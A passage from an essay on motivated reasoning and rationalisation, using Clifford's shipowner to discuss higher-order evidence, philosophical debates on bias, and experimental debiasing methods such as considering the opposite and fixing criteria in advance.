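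Jettinghoff asked several samples of Americans what should guide beliefs about matters of fact. Their answers fell into three groups. Empiricists thought that accuracy should count and mostly rejected other considerations. Moralists thought that accuracy and morality should both count. The third group, whom Jettinghoff calls "indiscriminates", also approved of believing things because they feel good, and objected less than the others to believing things because one's friends do. In a sample of 1,249 that resembled the American population in sex, party and education, 20% were empiricists, 49% were moralists and 31% were indiscriminates. The proportions varied widely between samples, with empiricists making up 10% to 35%.

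Two experiments with about 1,260 people each tested whether people reason as they say they should. Participants took a test of emotional or analytic intelligence and received a false score, 20 percentiles above or below what they had predicted. They rated how useful the skill was before and after seeing the score. On average, they rated it slightly less useful after a bad score than after a good one. Only the people who approved of reasoning this way showed the bias clearly, so Jettinghoff concludes that motivated reasoners may not need an illusion of objectivity.

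That conclusion seems too strong. The average effect was less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale in each experiment, so a small bias among the other groups would have been hard to see. In the second experiment, the difference between indiscriminates and moralists was not statistically significant. Participants also answered the questions about belief after receiving their scores, which could have affected their answers. And the indiscriminates tended to agree with most statements put to them, so some may have been answering carelessly.

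In Jettinghoff's last two experiments, however, empiricists with a moral motive also became more willing to count an anecdote as evidence if it suited them. They had said that beliefs should follow the evidence, so either they made an exception they hadn't mentioned or they didn't notice what they were doing.

People therefore sometimes know about their own motivated reasoning, and they can often report a motive they are proud of. They are less likely to report self-interest or a wish to feel clever, the motives they most need to notice, because few people would defend either as a reason to believe something.

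An admirable motive can hide a shabby one. Clifford's shipowner told himself that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders of dishonesty. If someone had asked whether anything besides the evidence had affected his judgment, he might truthfully have mentioned his sense of fairness, but he would have been less likely to mention the cost of the overhaul.

### The same decisions from an algorithm

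People who can recognise bias in general may still fail to see it in their own judgments. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge had participants make a series of decisions that attributes such as race or age might influence. Participants then looked for bias either in their own decisions or in those of an algorithm trained on their decisions. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when these were identical to their own.

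The participants were more lenient towards themselves, and suspicion of algorithms doesn't seem to explain why. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm trained on their decisions as in decisions made by other people.

The participants could evidently see the pattern and knew that it counted as bias, but they were less likely to find bias when they thought the decisions were their own. They could then remember what they had meant to do, and they had a reason to want to find no bias. Either could make them more lenient, and neither would apply when they thought they were judging an algorithm. They were also more willing to correct the decisions when they believed that an algorithm had made them.

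This worked because the participants had made many decisions, which together could show a pattern. An owner of twenty ships might see from his records that he had overhauled only the ones that were cheap to repair, and might object at once if he thought the records were a competitor's. Clifford's shipowner made only one decision, about one ship, so he would find no pattern even if he thought someone else had made it.

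## How far to trust a belief that may be rationalised

Suppose the shipowner knows about this research. He has concluded that his ship is sound, which saves him the cost of an overhaul, and he finds nothing wrong when he rechecks his reasoning. But he also knows that he would probably find nothing wrong if he were biased. He has learned nothing new about the ship, whose condition doesn't depend on his finances, but it seems he should now be less sure that it is sound.

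He now has higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself. The philosopher David Christensen, in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), explains the difference with weather forecasts. An updated forecast may make someone less confident of sunshine without suggesting that they had reasoned badly. Learning that their past predictions were too optimistic may also lower their confidence, but only by suggesting that they tend to reason badly about the weather.

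### The drugged coffee

Christensen imagines a volunteer who agrees to take a drug that ruins people's ability to solve simple logic puzzles. The 80% of people it affects almost always get the answers wrong but feel normal and extremely confident. Before the experiment, the volunteer drinks a coffee and tries a practice puzzle in which all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then the experimenters tell him that the drug was in the coffee.

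Christensen thinks the volunteer should now be much less confident in his answer, even if he is one of the lucky 20% and reasoned perfectly. It would be foolish to bet heavily on it. If he had been working out a dose for a critically ill patient, he would have to ask somebody else to check it.

The volunteer can't establish that he is immune to the drug by arguing that he can see his answer is right, because people whom the drug had affected could say the same about their wrong answers, with the same conviction. Christensen therefore says that the volunteer has to "bracket" his original reasons, which means setting them aside, at least to some extent, while he judges how far to trust himself.

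A similar argument applies to the shipowner:

1. People who would gain from a conclusion are more likely to reach it through faulty reasoning.
2. The owner would gain from concluding that his ship is sound, and he has no independent evidence that he is an exception.
3. When he judges how reliable his reasoning was, he should set that reasoning aside to at least some extent.
4. He should be no more confident in his conclusion than this judgment of his reliability allows.

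If he set his confidence as though nothing could have biased him, he should therefore lower it. The argument does not establish by how much. The experiments with forensic experts and coloured balls suggest that a stake affects some people's conclusions a lot and other people's hardly at all, so no single discount is right for everyone.

### What it is worth to feel objective

The owner may think that he does have evidence of being an exception, because he feels objective. Some invented rates show how little that could be worth. Suppose that 30% of owners who conclude that their ships are sound have reasoned with a bias, and that 95% of the biased owners and 98% of the unbiased ones feel objective. The chance that an owner who feels objective is biased is then

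(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.285 / 0.971,

or about 29%. Looking inward has lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Now suppose that an outside check flags 70% of biased reasoning and 20% of unbiased reasoning. If it flags the owner's reasoning, the chance that he is biased rises to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 60%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 14%. Even this mediocre check is far more informative than his feeling of objectivity.

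Suppose also that when owners conclude that their ship is sound, unbiased owners are right 90% of the time and biased owners 50% of the time, and that neither check's result depends on the ship's condition.

| What the owner learns | Chance that he was biased | Chance that the ship is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 30% | 78% |
| He feels objective | 29% | 78% |
| He feels biased | 52% | 69% |
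| The outside check clears him | 14% | 84% |
| The outside check flags him | 60% | 66% |

Feeling biased would be some evidence that he was, but at these rates fewer than three owners in a hundred would feel it. Of a thousand owners, 285 would be biased without feeling it, and 14 would feel biased when they were not.

Thomas Kelly argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether you are biased. He also argues that people can count as biased because of their social environment, even if their minds are working impeccably. If he is right about that, even the most perceptive introspection could miss a bias, because part of what makes the person biased lies outside their mind.

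### Whether good reasons still count

Kelly and several other philosophers doubt that people must fully set aside their original reasoning. The volunteer did solve the puzzle, and it seems odd that this should count for nothing. Two shipowners might have the same amount of money at stake and both feel objective, though one has weighed ten favourable surveys properly and the other has explained away six damning ones. If both must ignore their reasoning about the ship, they are left with the same higher-order evidence and should presumably discount their conclusions equally. Kelly can say that the first owner is entitled to more confidence because he responded correctly to better evidence.

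Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' critical review of Kelly's 2022 book *Bias* quotes him as saying that an unbiased person is generally "in a stronger position to rationally resist skeptical pressure" than a biased one. Kelly also speculates that the gap between them tends to grow. Someone with accurate views of a subject is more likely to judge other people and sources accurately, and so to learn more, while someone with biased views is more likely to trust the wrong sources.

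The review objects that being reliable is different from being rational. It describes a hypothetical man called Truenorth, who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence of it. Blindfolded and spun around, he points north correctly ten times, though nobody tells him the results. According to the review, he is no more rational in believing that he is pointing north than somebody who guesses correctly.

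The comparison is a little unfair to the careful owner, who has ten surveys he could show to anybody, whereas Truenorth has no reasons at all. But the careless owner also thinks he responded correctly to his evidence, so he would claim Kelly's permission just as readily. Kelly may be right about what each owner is entitled to believe, but neither owner can use this to find out whether he is the careful one.

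The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Christensen points out that people who reject the demand to set their reasoning aside completely can still accept that they should discount it somewhat. The drug case makes the choice seem stark because the drug is so powerful. Some people told Christensen that the volunteer should be at most 20% confident in his answer, others that he should remain fully confident, and others something in between. With the invented rates for shipowners, even the full discount only lowers the owner's confidence from 90% to 78%.

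Christensen notes that higher-order evidence often matters only to the person it is about, so other people can still use the original evidence. If the volunteer's friend has not taken the drug, she can be sure that Ferdinand is not a bull, even though she knows everything the volunteer knows. Likewise, a surveyor with no stake in the ship could read the owner's file and rely on it fully, because the owner's debts are a reason to doubt only his own reading of it.

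### Where a belief came from

Explaining where a belief came from does not by itself count against it, though a remark like "You only believe that because it saves you money" sounds like a refutation. Roger White examines such remarks in *You just believe that because*. In one of his examples, he believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby has a boy's name. That memory explains his belief and also supports it.

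The shipowner's case is different because the price of an overhaul has no bearing on whether the timbers are rotten. But his belief might have other support. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe people who start with a biased opinion, look into the question, and happen to find fully satisfactory grounds for the opinion. If they now hold it because of those grounds, its biased origin no longer matters.

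Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for whether a belief is rationalised. If your reasons had not been available, would you have stayed about as confident anyway? And if you had not preferred this conclusion, would you still have thought those reasons good enough? A shipowner might learn the answer to the first question by accident. If a surveyor withdraws a favourable report on his ship and he finds another reason to trust it the same day, the report probably contributed little to his confidence. He can't check the second, because he can't find out how he would judge his reasons if he had no money in the ship. Neither test is conclusive, since even a determined rationaliser sometimes finds excellent reasons.

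A belief can also rest on an older rationalisation. In one of their examples, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 note instead of a $1 note in her change, and she persuades herself that she may keep it. Later she sees Julio keep extra change in a café. She remembers her earlier judgment, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that he may keep his. She has no stake in Julio's change and reasons fairly about it, so checking that reasoning for bias would not reveal the earlier rationalisation.

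People also tend to use this kind of criticism selectively. The experiments in *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* suggest that people are more sceptical of a scientific explanation of their own beliefs if it appeals to a malfunction, but less sceptical of such explanations of beliefs they oppose. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, observes that we often reject what people tell us by attributing a bias to them, as when someone dismisses climate researchers because of oil industry money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that hastily concluding that an opponent is rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, since it gives us an excuse to ignore their arguments.

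### Correcting a bias with a biased mind

The owner might try to correct his bias by rechecking his argument more strictly. In *Distrusting Reason* (1999), the philosopher Hilary Kornblith gives a reason to doubt that this will work. Many arguments depend on what seems plausible, and a rationaliser's motive also affects what seems plausible to him. When the owner asks whether he has been too generous to the builders, he relies on the same sense of plausibility that may have been too generous to begin with.

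Small errors can compound. Suppose his argument involves ten separate judgments about the evidence, and at each one his wish multiplies the odds that the ship is sound by 1.2. He would hardly notice any single error, but together they multiply the odds by about 6, which is enough to turn evenly balanced evidence into 86% confidence.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that professional philosophers probably rationalise about as much as anybody else, even though examining arguments is their job. Moral and philosophical questions matter to people, rarely have answers that anyone can check, and leave a great deal to judgment. Immanuel Kant, for example, one of the most respected moral philosophers, may have been rationalising when he argued that women and servants should not vote and that the law does not protect children born outside marriage.

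The experimental evidence is thinner. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral dilemmas to philosophers and other people, the order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' verdicts as much as everyone else's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as the others to then endorse general principles that fitted their verdicts. This looks like finding reasons for a conclusion already fixed by the order of the questions, but nobody has a stake in that order. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also relied partly on Kahan's finding that careful thinkers are more prone to motivated reasoning, which later studies have mostly failed to confirm. So there is decent evidence that philosophical training does not prevent rationalisation, but little evidence that it makes rationalisation worse.

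Philosophers sometimes reach conclusions they dislike. For example, Peter Singer has convinced some philosophers that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, though presumably few of those philosophers wanted this to be true.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask when it becomes irresponsible for a philosopher to stay just as confident after learning how common rationalisation may be, but they do not say how much confidence to give up. In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett suggests that philosophers could set aside doubts about the reliability of their own reasoning while they work out their views, and then hold those views sincerely without quite believing them. That might suit a seminar, but it is harder to apply when someone has to act on a belief, such as a shipowner deciding whether to sail.

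Trying to compensate can fail completely. Christensen describes Andy Egan and Adam Elga's example of a man who always chooses the wrong direction at difficult junctions. When he notices this and goes against his first inclination, he is still wrong. Egan and Elga recommend that he form no opinion about which way to go. Christensen adds a case in which even that is impossible. A credible psychologist tells someone that they underestimate the intelligence of people with certain accents, that their attempts to compensate will fail, and that they can't avoid forming such opinions. Perhaps all they can reasonably do is keep those opinions while believing that they are biased.

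The owner is better off, because he can apply a discount without going back over his argument. The 78% in the table is based on how often owners in his position are right, not on his opinion of the repair records. But his wish can still affect his choice of rates. If he decides that only 5% of owners like him are biased, the same calculation gives a confidence of 88%. It would be safer if somebody else chose the rates.

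### Doubt that spreads to everything

If bias is so common and so hard to notice, we apparently have reason to doubt all our beliefs, including the belief that we may be biased. Schoenfield (2022) turns this into a challenge for anyone who thinks that people should give up beliefs because of higher-order evidence. We can set aside any belief and ask whether we would then have reason to adopt it. When the answer is no, we sometimes abandon the belief and sometimes keep it anyway. Schoenfield argues that reasoning aimed at truth cannot tell us which to do. If so, we can't justify giving up beliefs in cases like the drugged coffee without also giving up all our others.

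Averaging over the possible chances of bias removes part of the worry. Suppose the owner doubts the figure of 30% and thinks the true chance of bias could equally well be 10% or 50%. The ship has an 86% chance of being sound in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, and the average is still 78%. Being unsure how likely he is to be biased therefore gives him no reason to keep lowering his confidence, or to go back to 90% unless he has some reason to think that 30% was too high.

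The rest of the worry is harder to answer. One could reply that the owner has specific evidence against his belief about the ship, the price of the overhaul, and nothing comparable against his belief that today is Tuesday. This is roughly how sensible people decide what to doubt, but it would not satisfy Schoenfield, because recognising that difference requires trusting some beliefs that a thorough doubter would set aside.

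Kelly accepts that people can have knowledge despite a bias. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a reply to his critics, he defends the suggestion that we know sceptical hypotheses to be false and that this is a case of "biased knowing". On that view, someone with a biased belief can't conclude from his bias alone that he lacks knowledge. But this offers him little reassurance, since he might be both biased and wrong.

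### Overcorrection

People who take these arguments seriously may overcorrect and reject a belief because they wanted it to be true. On the invented rates, 78 of every 100 owners who conclude that their ships are sound are right, so an owner who rejected that conclusion for this reason would be wrong 78% of the time. He would be treating his wish as evidence that the ship is rotten, but a wish that has nothing to do with the condition of the timbers is not evidence either way.

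Even the correct discount is accurate only for the group as a whole, not for each person in it. A confidence of 78% is 12 points too low for someone who reasoned without bias and could have been 90% confident, and 28 points too high for someone biased, whose conclusions are right only half the time. People can do better only by finding evidence of which group they belong to, so even a mediocre outside check is worth having.

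A person can also discount the same conclusion twice. Suppose the owner distrusts himself, orders another survey from a stranger, and gets a favourable report. If he then distrusts the report because it is a relief, he is correcting for a bias that did not influence it.

Kelly's book defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. By this definition, someone is biased if they accept every unwelcome conclusion at once and discount every welcome one more than the evidence justifies, because they depart from the standard in a predictable direction. They may even enjoy doing this, if they like to think of themselves as someone who faces hard truths.

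People sometimes have good grounds for favouring a conclusion from the start. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice-cream manufacturers' group which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A reader who expects a flaw in the study and looks for it is not rationalising, because the source gives them a good reason to expect one.

### Blame for a bias that nobody could feel

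Clifford held the shipowner guilty despite his sincerity, whereas Neil Levy doubts that people are generally responsible for biases they rarely notice.

Christensen's dosing example suggests how both could be partly right. If a doctor prescribes a dose without knowing that her coffee contained a drug that impairs reasoning, she has done nothing wrong, however bad her reasoning. Once somebody tells her, she has to get a second opinion. If she doesn't, she is at fault even if she turns out to be immune to the drug and the dose was correct. This fits Clifford's view that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if his ship had arrived safely. The doctor can act on the warning even though she cannot feel the drug working.

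The shipowner had reason to distrust his belief that the ship was sound, because an overhaul would cost him money. If he had been buying the ship, he would hardly have accepted the word of even an honest-seeming seller, because he would have known that the seller stood to gain from the sale.

Other people have less warning. The men who valued experience over education when the better-educated candidate was a woman may have had no idea that her sex had affected them. It is hard to blame them for not noticing, though a woman rejected this way still has a complaint. Christensen (2021) mentions psychological evidence of one's own sexism as another kind of higher-order evidence. A man who receives such evidence and still relies on his judgment alone when hiring is like the doctor who ignores what she has heard about the coffee.

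Syndicate's *Believing Against the Evidence* describes an old puzzle about whether it makes sense to judge beliefs morally, since moral categories seem to apply to actions. But the owner did act when he sent the ship to sea, and his guilt for that may hardly depend on whether he was biased. Suppose the ship carries 200 emigrants and, as before, a sound ship comes home 99 times in 100 and an unsound one 90 times in 100. If he should be 78% sure that the ship is sound, there is about a 3% chance that it will sink, or six expected deaths. If he reasoned impeccably and should be 90% sure, the chance is still 1.9%, or about four expected deaths, compared with two if he knew the ship was sound. So an unbiased owner would also have had good reason to order an inspection.

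Clifford wanted to condemn the shipowner's belief as well as his decision to let the ship sail. Ambardekar (2024) recounts that Clifford, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Nietzsche all thought people have a duty to scrutinise their beliefs, while Kornblith has more recently questioned the value of such reflection, which he judges by how reliably it leads to the truth. Suppose the owner takes this duty seriously, spends an evening honestly searching his conscience, finds nothing wrong, and lets the ship sail. He is a better man than an owner who never asked, but on the invented rates he has learned almost nothing, and the emigrants are no safer. He owed them a survey of the ship by someone who would not profit from a favourable answer.

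## Mental exercises for countering one's own bias

The owner who spent an evening searching his conscience could have used the time better, because looking for a bias helps only if you can find it. Some exercises avoid this problem because they consist of steps for handling the evidence, which people can follow whether or not they suspect themselves of bias.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

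Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared an exercise of this kind with a plain appeal to fairness. They repeated the death penalty experiment with its two invented studies. They told some participants to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The appeal to fairness did little, and people still gave higher ratings to the study they agreed with. Considering the opposite result removed this bias.

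People who think they are already being fair can agree with a request to be fair and change nothing, because acting on it would require them to notice where they had been unfair. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murders fell after a state introduced executions. She imagines the same study finding that murders rose, and it occurs to her that the police force might also have changed in those years. That objection applies to the actual finding too. She has examined a welcome result as critically as an unwelcome one, without having noticed that she was being lenient.

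Appeals to neutrality also failed in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020). In a class exercise, 391 law students were randomly assigned to argue for or against the government in a mock Supreme Court case. Afterwards, more than half of the government's advocates predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of its opponents. In two of the six semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

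Spamann doubts that this bias is motivated, because it lasts after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour their side. They may just have built a consistent story while preparing their arguments. Considering the opposite seems to help with unmotivated errors too. In another 1984 experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality, and drawing their attention to the opposite possibility again worked better than telling them to be fair. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against a suggested figure made experts less prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just heard. So the exercise may work by bringing neglected evidence to mind, whatever caused the neglect. It is less clear whether it can overcome a strong wish to believe something.

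### The same accident from two sides

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein review a series of experiments in which people had something to gain. Most used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision, and the evidence did not clearly show who was at fault. Students worked in pairs, one on each side. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had too. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted how much a judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair.

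According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the students had 30 minutes to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to the students, and they earned another dollar if they predicted the award to within $5,000.

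In the 1993 experiment, according to McAdams (1998), plaintiffs predicted awards averaging $14,527 higher than defendants did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Pairs who disagreed more were less likely to settle, but that could have been because stubborn people both expect a lot and refuse to compromise.

The researchers varied when students learned which side they were on. 72% of pairs settled when students knew before reading the evidence, compared with 94% when they found out only after reading it and making their estimates. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. They consider the replication successful, although their own Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The bias in predictions has appeared in several other experiments,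 so it is better established than the effect on settlement.

Professional negotiators may do something similar. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes a study in which school boards and teachers' unions named towns comparable to their own. The boards listed towns with low salaries and the unions listed towns with high ones. Little overlap between the lists strongly predicted a strike. Some negotiators may have chosen their lists tactically, though, without believing the towns were comparable.

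### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Explaining the bias to the students did not help. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that students who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Their predictions stayed as far apart as before, and they settled no more often. According to Scientific American, writing an essay about the other side's point of view also did not help.

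Listing the weaknesses in their own case helped negotiators reach a settlement. Babcock and colleagues had 98 business students negotiate the same lawsuit in pairs, and about half of them wrote such a list first. Only 1 of the 23 pairs with lists failed to settle, compared with 9 of the 26 pairs without them. That is a difference of 30 percentage points, but with so few pairs the size of the benefit is uncertain (the approximate 95% confidence interval is 10 to 50 points). The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 with the lists and $21,783 without them.

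A student who accepts that people are biased can still think he is an exception. Listing the weaknesses in his own case requires him to look for them. Writing an essay about the other side may not, since he can describe what his opponent thinks without asking whether any of it is true.

The students who listed weaknesses also had the bias explained to them, according to the original instructions quoted in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019). The explanation had no effect by itself, so the list probably made the difference, but the two may have worked together.

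Stark and Milyavsky then had 468 law students act as lawyers in the same case and gave half of them a slightly shortened version of these instructions. The plaintiff's lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did when neither side got the instructions, and $3,065 lower when both did. The gap changed by about $11,200, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −$900 to $23,400, so this study alone can't rule out that the instructions had no effect on the predictions.

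The lists did little to bring the students' ideas of fairness closer together. The gap between what the two sides considered a fair settlement was $16,351 without a list and $15,684 with one. A student can admit every weakness in her case, lower her prediction of what a judge would award, and still think her client deserves the money. Similarly, a shipowner who lists his ship's defects might raise his estimate of the danger and still think it reasonable to ask the emigrants to take the risk.

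The most discouraging result comes from *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010), in which 481 American lawyers with a case set for trial stated the least they hoped to achieve and their chance of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Some also wrote down reasons why they might fall short, but this made no difference. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist such exercises more when they care about a real case. The lawyers may also have thought of those reasons already while preparing for trial, and so learned nothing new by writing them down. Under either explanation, the shipowner is more like these lawyers than like a student playing for a few dollars.

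### Imagining that the evidence pointed the other way

Julia Galef, an American writer on reasoning, recommends several thought experiments in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). In her "selective skeptic test", you imagine that a piece of evidence supported the other side and consider how credible you would then find it. While writing the book, Galef came across a study that contradicted her argument, looked for flaws in its methods and found them. She then imagined that it had supported her, and realised she would have put it in the book. She went back to the studies she had planned to cite, checked them just as carefully, and had to drop most of them.

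This is almost the same instruction that Lord and colleagues tested. Galef's other tests are mainly proposals. In the "outsider test", people consider what someone else would do after taking over their situation today. In the "conformity test", they consider whether they would still hold an opinion if the people around them gave it up. People don't have to feel biased to use either test, but they have to remember to use it.

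Suppose the shipowner tries the selective skeptic test. A surveyor has spent an hour aboard and found no rot, and the owner is ready to let the ship sail. He imagines that the surveyor had found rot in the same inspection. He would have complained that the man was in a hurry and never looked under the floorboards, and both complaints also apply to the report he has.

He shouldn't conclude that a good report and a bad one deserve equal weight. If an hour's inspection finds rot in 40% of unsound ships and mistakenly reports it in 5% of sound ones, a report of rot has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.05, or 8, in favour of the ship being unsound. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, in favour of the ship being sound, which would raise his confidence from 50% to 61%. An hour is long enough to find rot but too short to rule it out. His imagined complaint is therefore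 a better reason to doubt the clean report he received than the bad one he imagined.

The owner only needs to think of an objection, even if he is wrong about how he would react to a bad report. He can then check the objection by asking the surveyor whether he looked under the floorboards.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed an exercise for detecting status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something considers whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they think it would, they have to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, they have reason to suspect that they are biased.

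Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Many people who object to raising it by medical means would also object to lowering it. They might reply that any change is risky, so Bostrom and Ord add a hypothetical case. A poison in the water is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and doctors cancel its effect with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison clears, and people will become more intelligent unless somebody intervenes. If it would seem wrong to prevent this increase, the original objection was probably not to higher intelligence itself.

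Suppose the shipowner has his ship surveyed every five years. He thinks surveying it more often would be a waste and less often would be reckless. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, he must explain why five years is best. He may have a good answer, or he may have chosen that interval when the ship was new and never thought about it again. But an owner who wanted to save money would say fewer surveys would be fine, and he would pass. The test can expose an attachment to the status quo, but it often misses other wishes. Bostrom and Ord defended it by argument and did not measure whether using it makes people less biased.

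### Debiasing training

Practice might make exercises like these more habitual. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game and a video that each taught people about several biases and how to reduce them. The game also gave players practice and personal feedback. The game reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two or more months later, while the video reduced each by at least 19% both times.

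The biases tested included confirmation bias, anchoring and the bias blind spot. Most of the tests gave people no reason to want a particular answer. The blind spot is closer to motivated reasoning, because people like to think they are impartial. But someone who has just had a lesson on it can learn to rate themselves more modestly without becoming less biased.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge tested the training outside the laboratory in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They studied 290 graduate students who solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students' timetables determined whether they had the training before or after the case, and none knew that the case was a test. Those trained before the case were less likely to choose the solution that a one-sided reading of the evidence supported.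 This is good evidence that the training carries over to a new problem, but weaker evidence that it would help the shipowner, because the students were not deciding whether to spend their own money.

### Making it less painful to be wrong

If people avoid thoughts they expect to be unpleasant, as Byrnes proposes, changing how those thoughts feel might help. Byrnes recommends making it less painful to be wrong and more rewarding to check. One way to make being wrong less painful is to "leave yourself a line of retreat", which means that before asking whether an unwelcome conclusion is true, you work out how you would cope if it were. The shipowner might find out what an overhaul would cost, who would lend him the money and how long the ship would be out of service. If he finds that he could manage, he has less reason to avoid the repair records. He can do this without detecting a bias, because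 he already knows which answer he dreads.

Byrnes suggests making checking more rewarding by taking pride in looking for flaws in one's own plans and spending time with people who admire the habit. He points out that few people deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they soon get wet if they are wrong. Mistaken political beliefs have no such immediate consequence, so people need another reason to care about accuracy. However, people who are proud of being open-minded also have a motive to believe that they already are, which makes this advice risky.

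Byrnes offers no experimental evidence for these suggestions. The closest research is on self-affirmation, in which people write about something they value before they read unwelcome evidence. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that this made people more open to evidence against their views on the death penalty. But in 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several research teams on political attitudes and beliefs, and these consistently found that self-affirmation had little effect. These results don't settle whether Byrnes's advice works, because self-affirmation is meant to make people feel secure in general, while a line of retreat deals with the particular thing they fear.

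### Going through the motions

The shipowner could do any of these exercises half-heartedly. He might list only minor problems with his ship, such as peeling paint and a bad-tempered cook, feel that he had faced the worst, and end up more confident than before. Byrnes would expect him to stop early, like the engineer looking for flaws in a design.

Stark and Milyavsky read the lists that students wrote in the bargaining studies and found that most had taken the task seriously and named sensible problems, usually more than one. One student on the defendant's side noted that the driver could remember very little of the day, which undermined his claim to have been sober enough to drive. But these students had little to lose by being honest, and the analysis left out seven others who had listed nothing.

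Trying harder can also backfire. In a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people listed either two or ten ways a historical event might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten found the task harder and then thought the actual outcome had been more inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. An owner who struggles to think of a tenth defect might similarly decide that his ship must be in good condition. It would be safer to look for two or three serious defects and judge each one, ignoring how hard they were to find.

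Some arithmetic shows how much confidence he could gain from the exercise. Suppose he is 70% sure that the ship is sound. If he looks properly, there is a 40% chance that he will find a problem that lowers his confidence to 55%. If he finds nothing, his confidence should rise to 80%, because

0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 80% = 70%.

Now suppose he looks so casually that he has only a 2% chance of finding such a problem. If he finds nothing, his confidence should rise to just 70.3%. So before he is reassured by a short list, he should ask how likely he was to write a longer one. If he has done the exercise for each of his twenty ships and felt reassured every time, either his ships are unusually good or he isn't trying to find their faults.

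## Procedures that do not rely on noticing bias

A shipowner who wants to believe his ship is sound can list its defects, name peeling paint as the worst, and keep his opinion, because he also decides how hard to look. Scientists, employers and courts have tried procedures that avoid this problem. Some remove the choice that a wish could influence, and others give the check to someone who doesn't have that wish. None of these procedures requires anyone to notice a bias, or even to admit that they might have one.

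### Setting the criteria first

The men who chose a manager for a construction company could favour a man because they decided which qualifications mattered after seeing who had them. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether setting the criteria first would prevent this. Participants considered a man or a woman for the job of police chief, and tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the male candidate had. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidate's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This was a small laboratory study with invented candidates, so it may have failed to detect some remaining discrimination.

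The remedy depends on timing. Participants could not tilt the criteria towards the man because they did not yet know which criteria would favour him. A shipowner who already knows that his masts are new and his hull is old could still favour his ship by announcing in advance that masts matter most, so he would do better to use rules he wrote for a different ship.

Rules set in advance can also control when he stops looking. The owner who needed a lead of one report to call his ship sound, but three to call it unsound, passed 47% of unsound ships. Suppose he instead commits himself to the majority verdict of three surveyors, each right two times in three as before. An unsound ship then passes only if at least two surveyors are wrong, which has a probability of

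3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27, or 26%.

This need not cost him more, since his old method took an average of 3.4 surveys to reach a verdict on an unsound ship. But he would now condemn 26% of sound ships, up from 7%. If he thinks that is too many, he can use a different rule, as long as he chooses it before the reports arrive.

### Hiding the answer

People who look for mistakes only when a result surprises them tend to keep the mistakes that support what they expected. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about real teaching programmes that had worked, then analysed data from an invented trial of a programme of the same kind. In the data, 99 stood for a missing test score. Applicants who forgot to remove the 99s found that the programme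 either helped or harmed pupils, depending on which version of the data they were randomly given.

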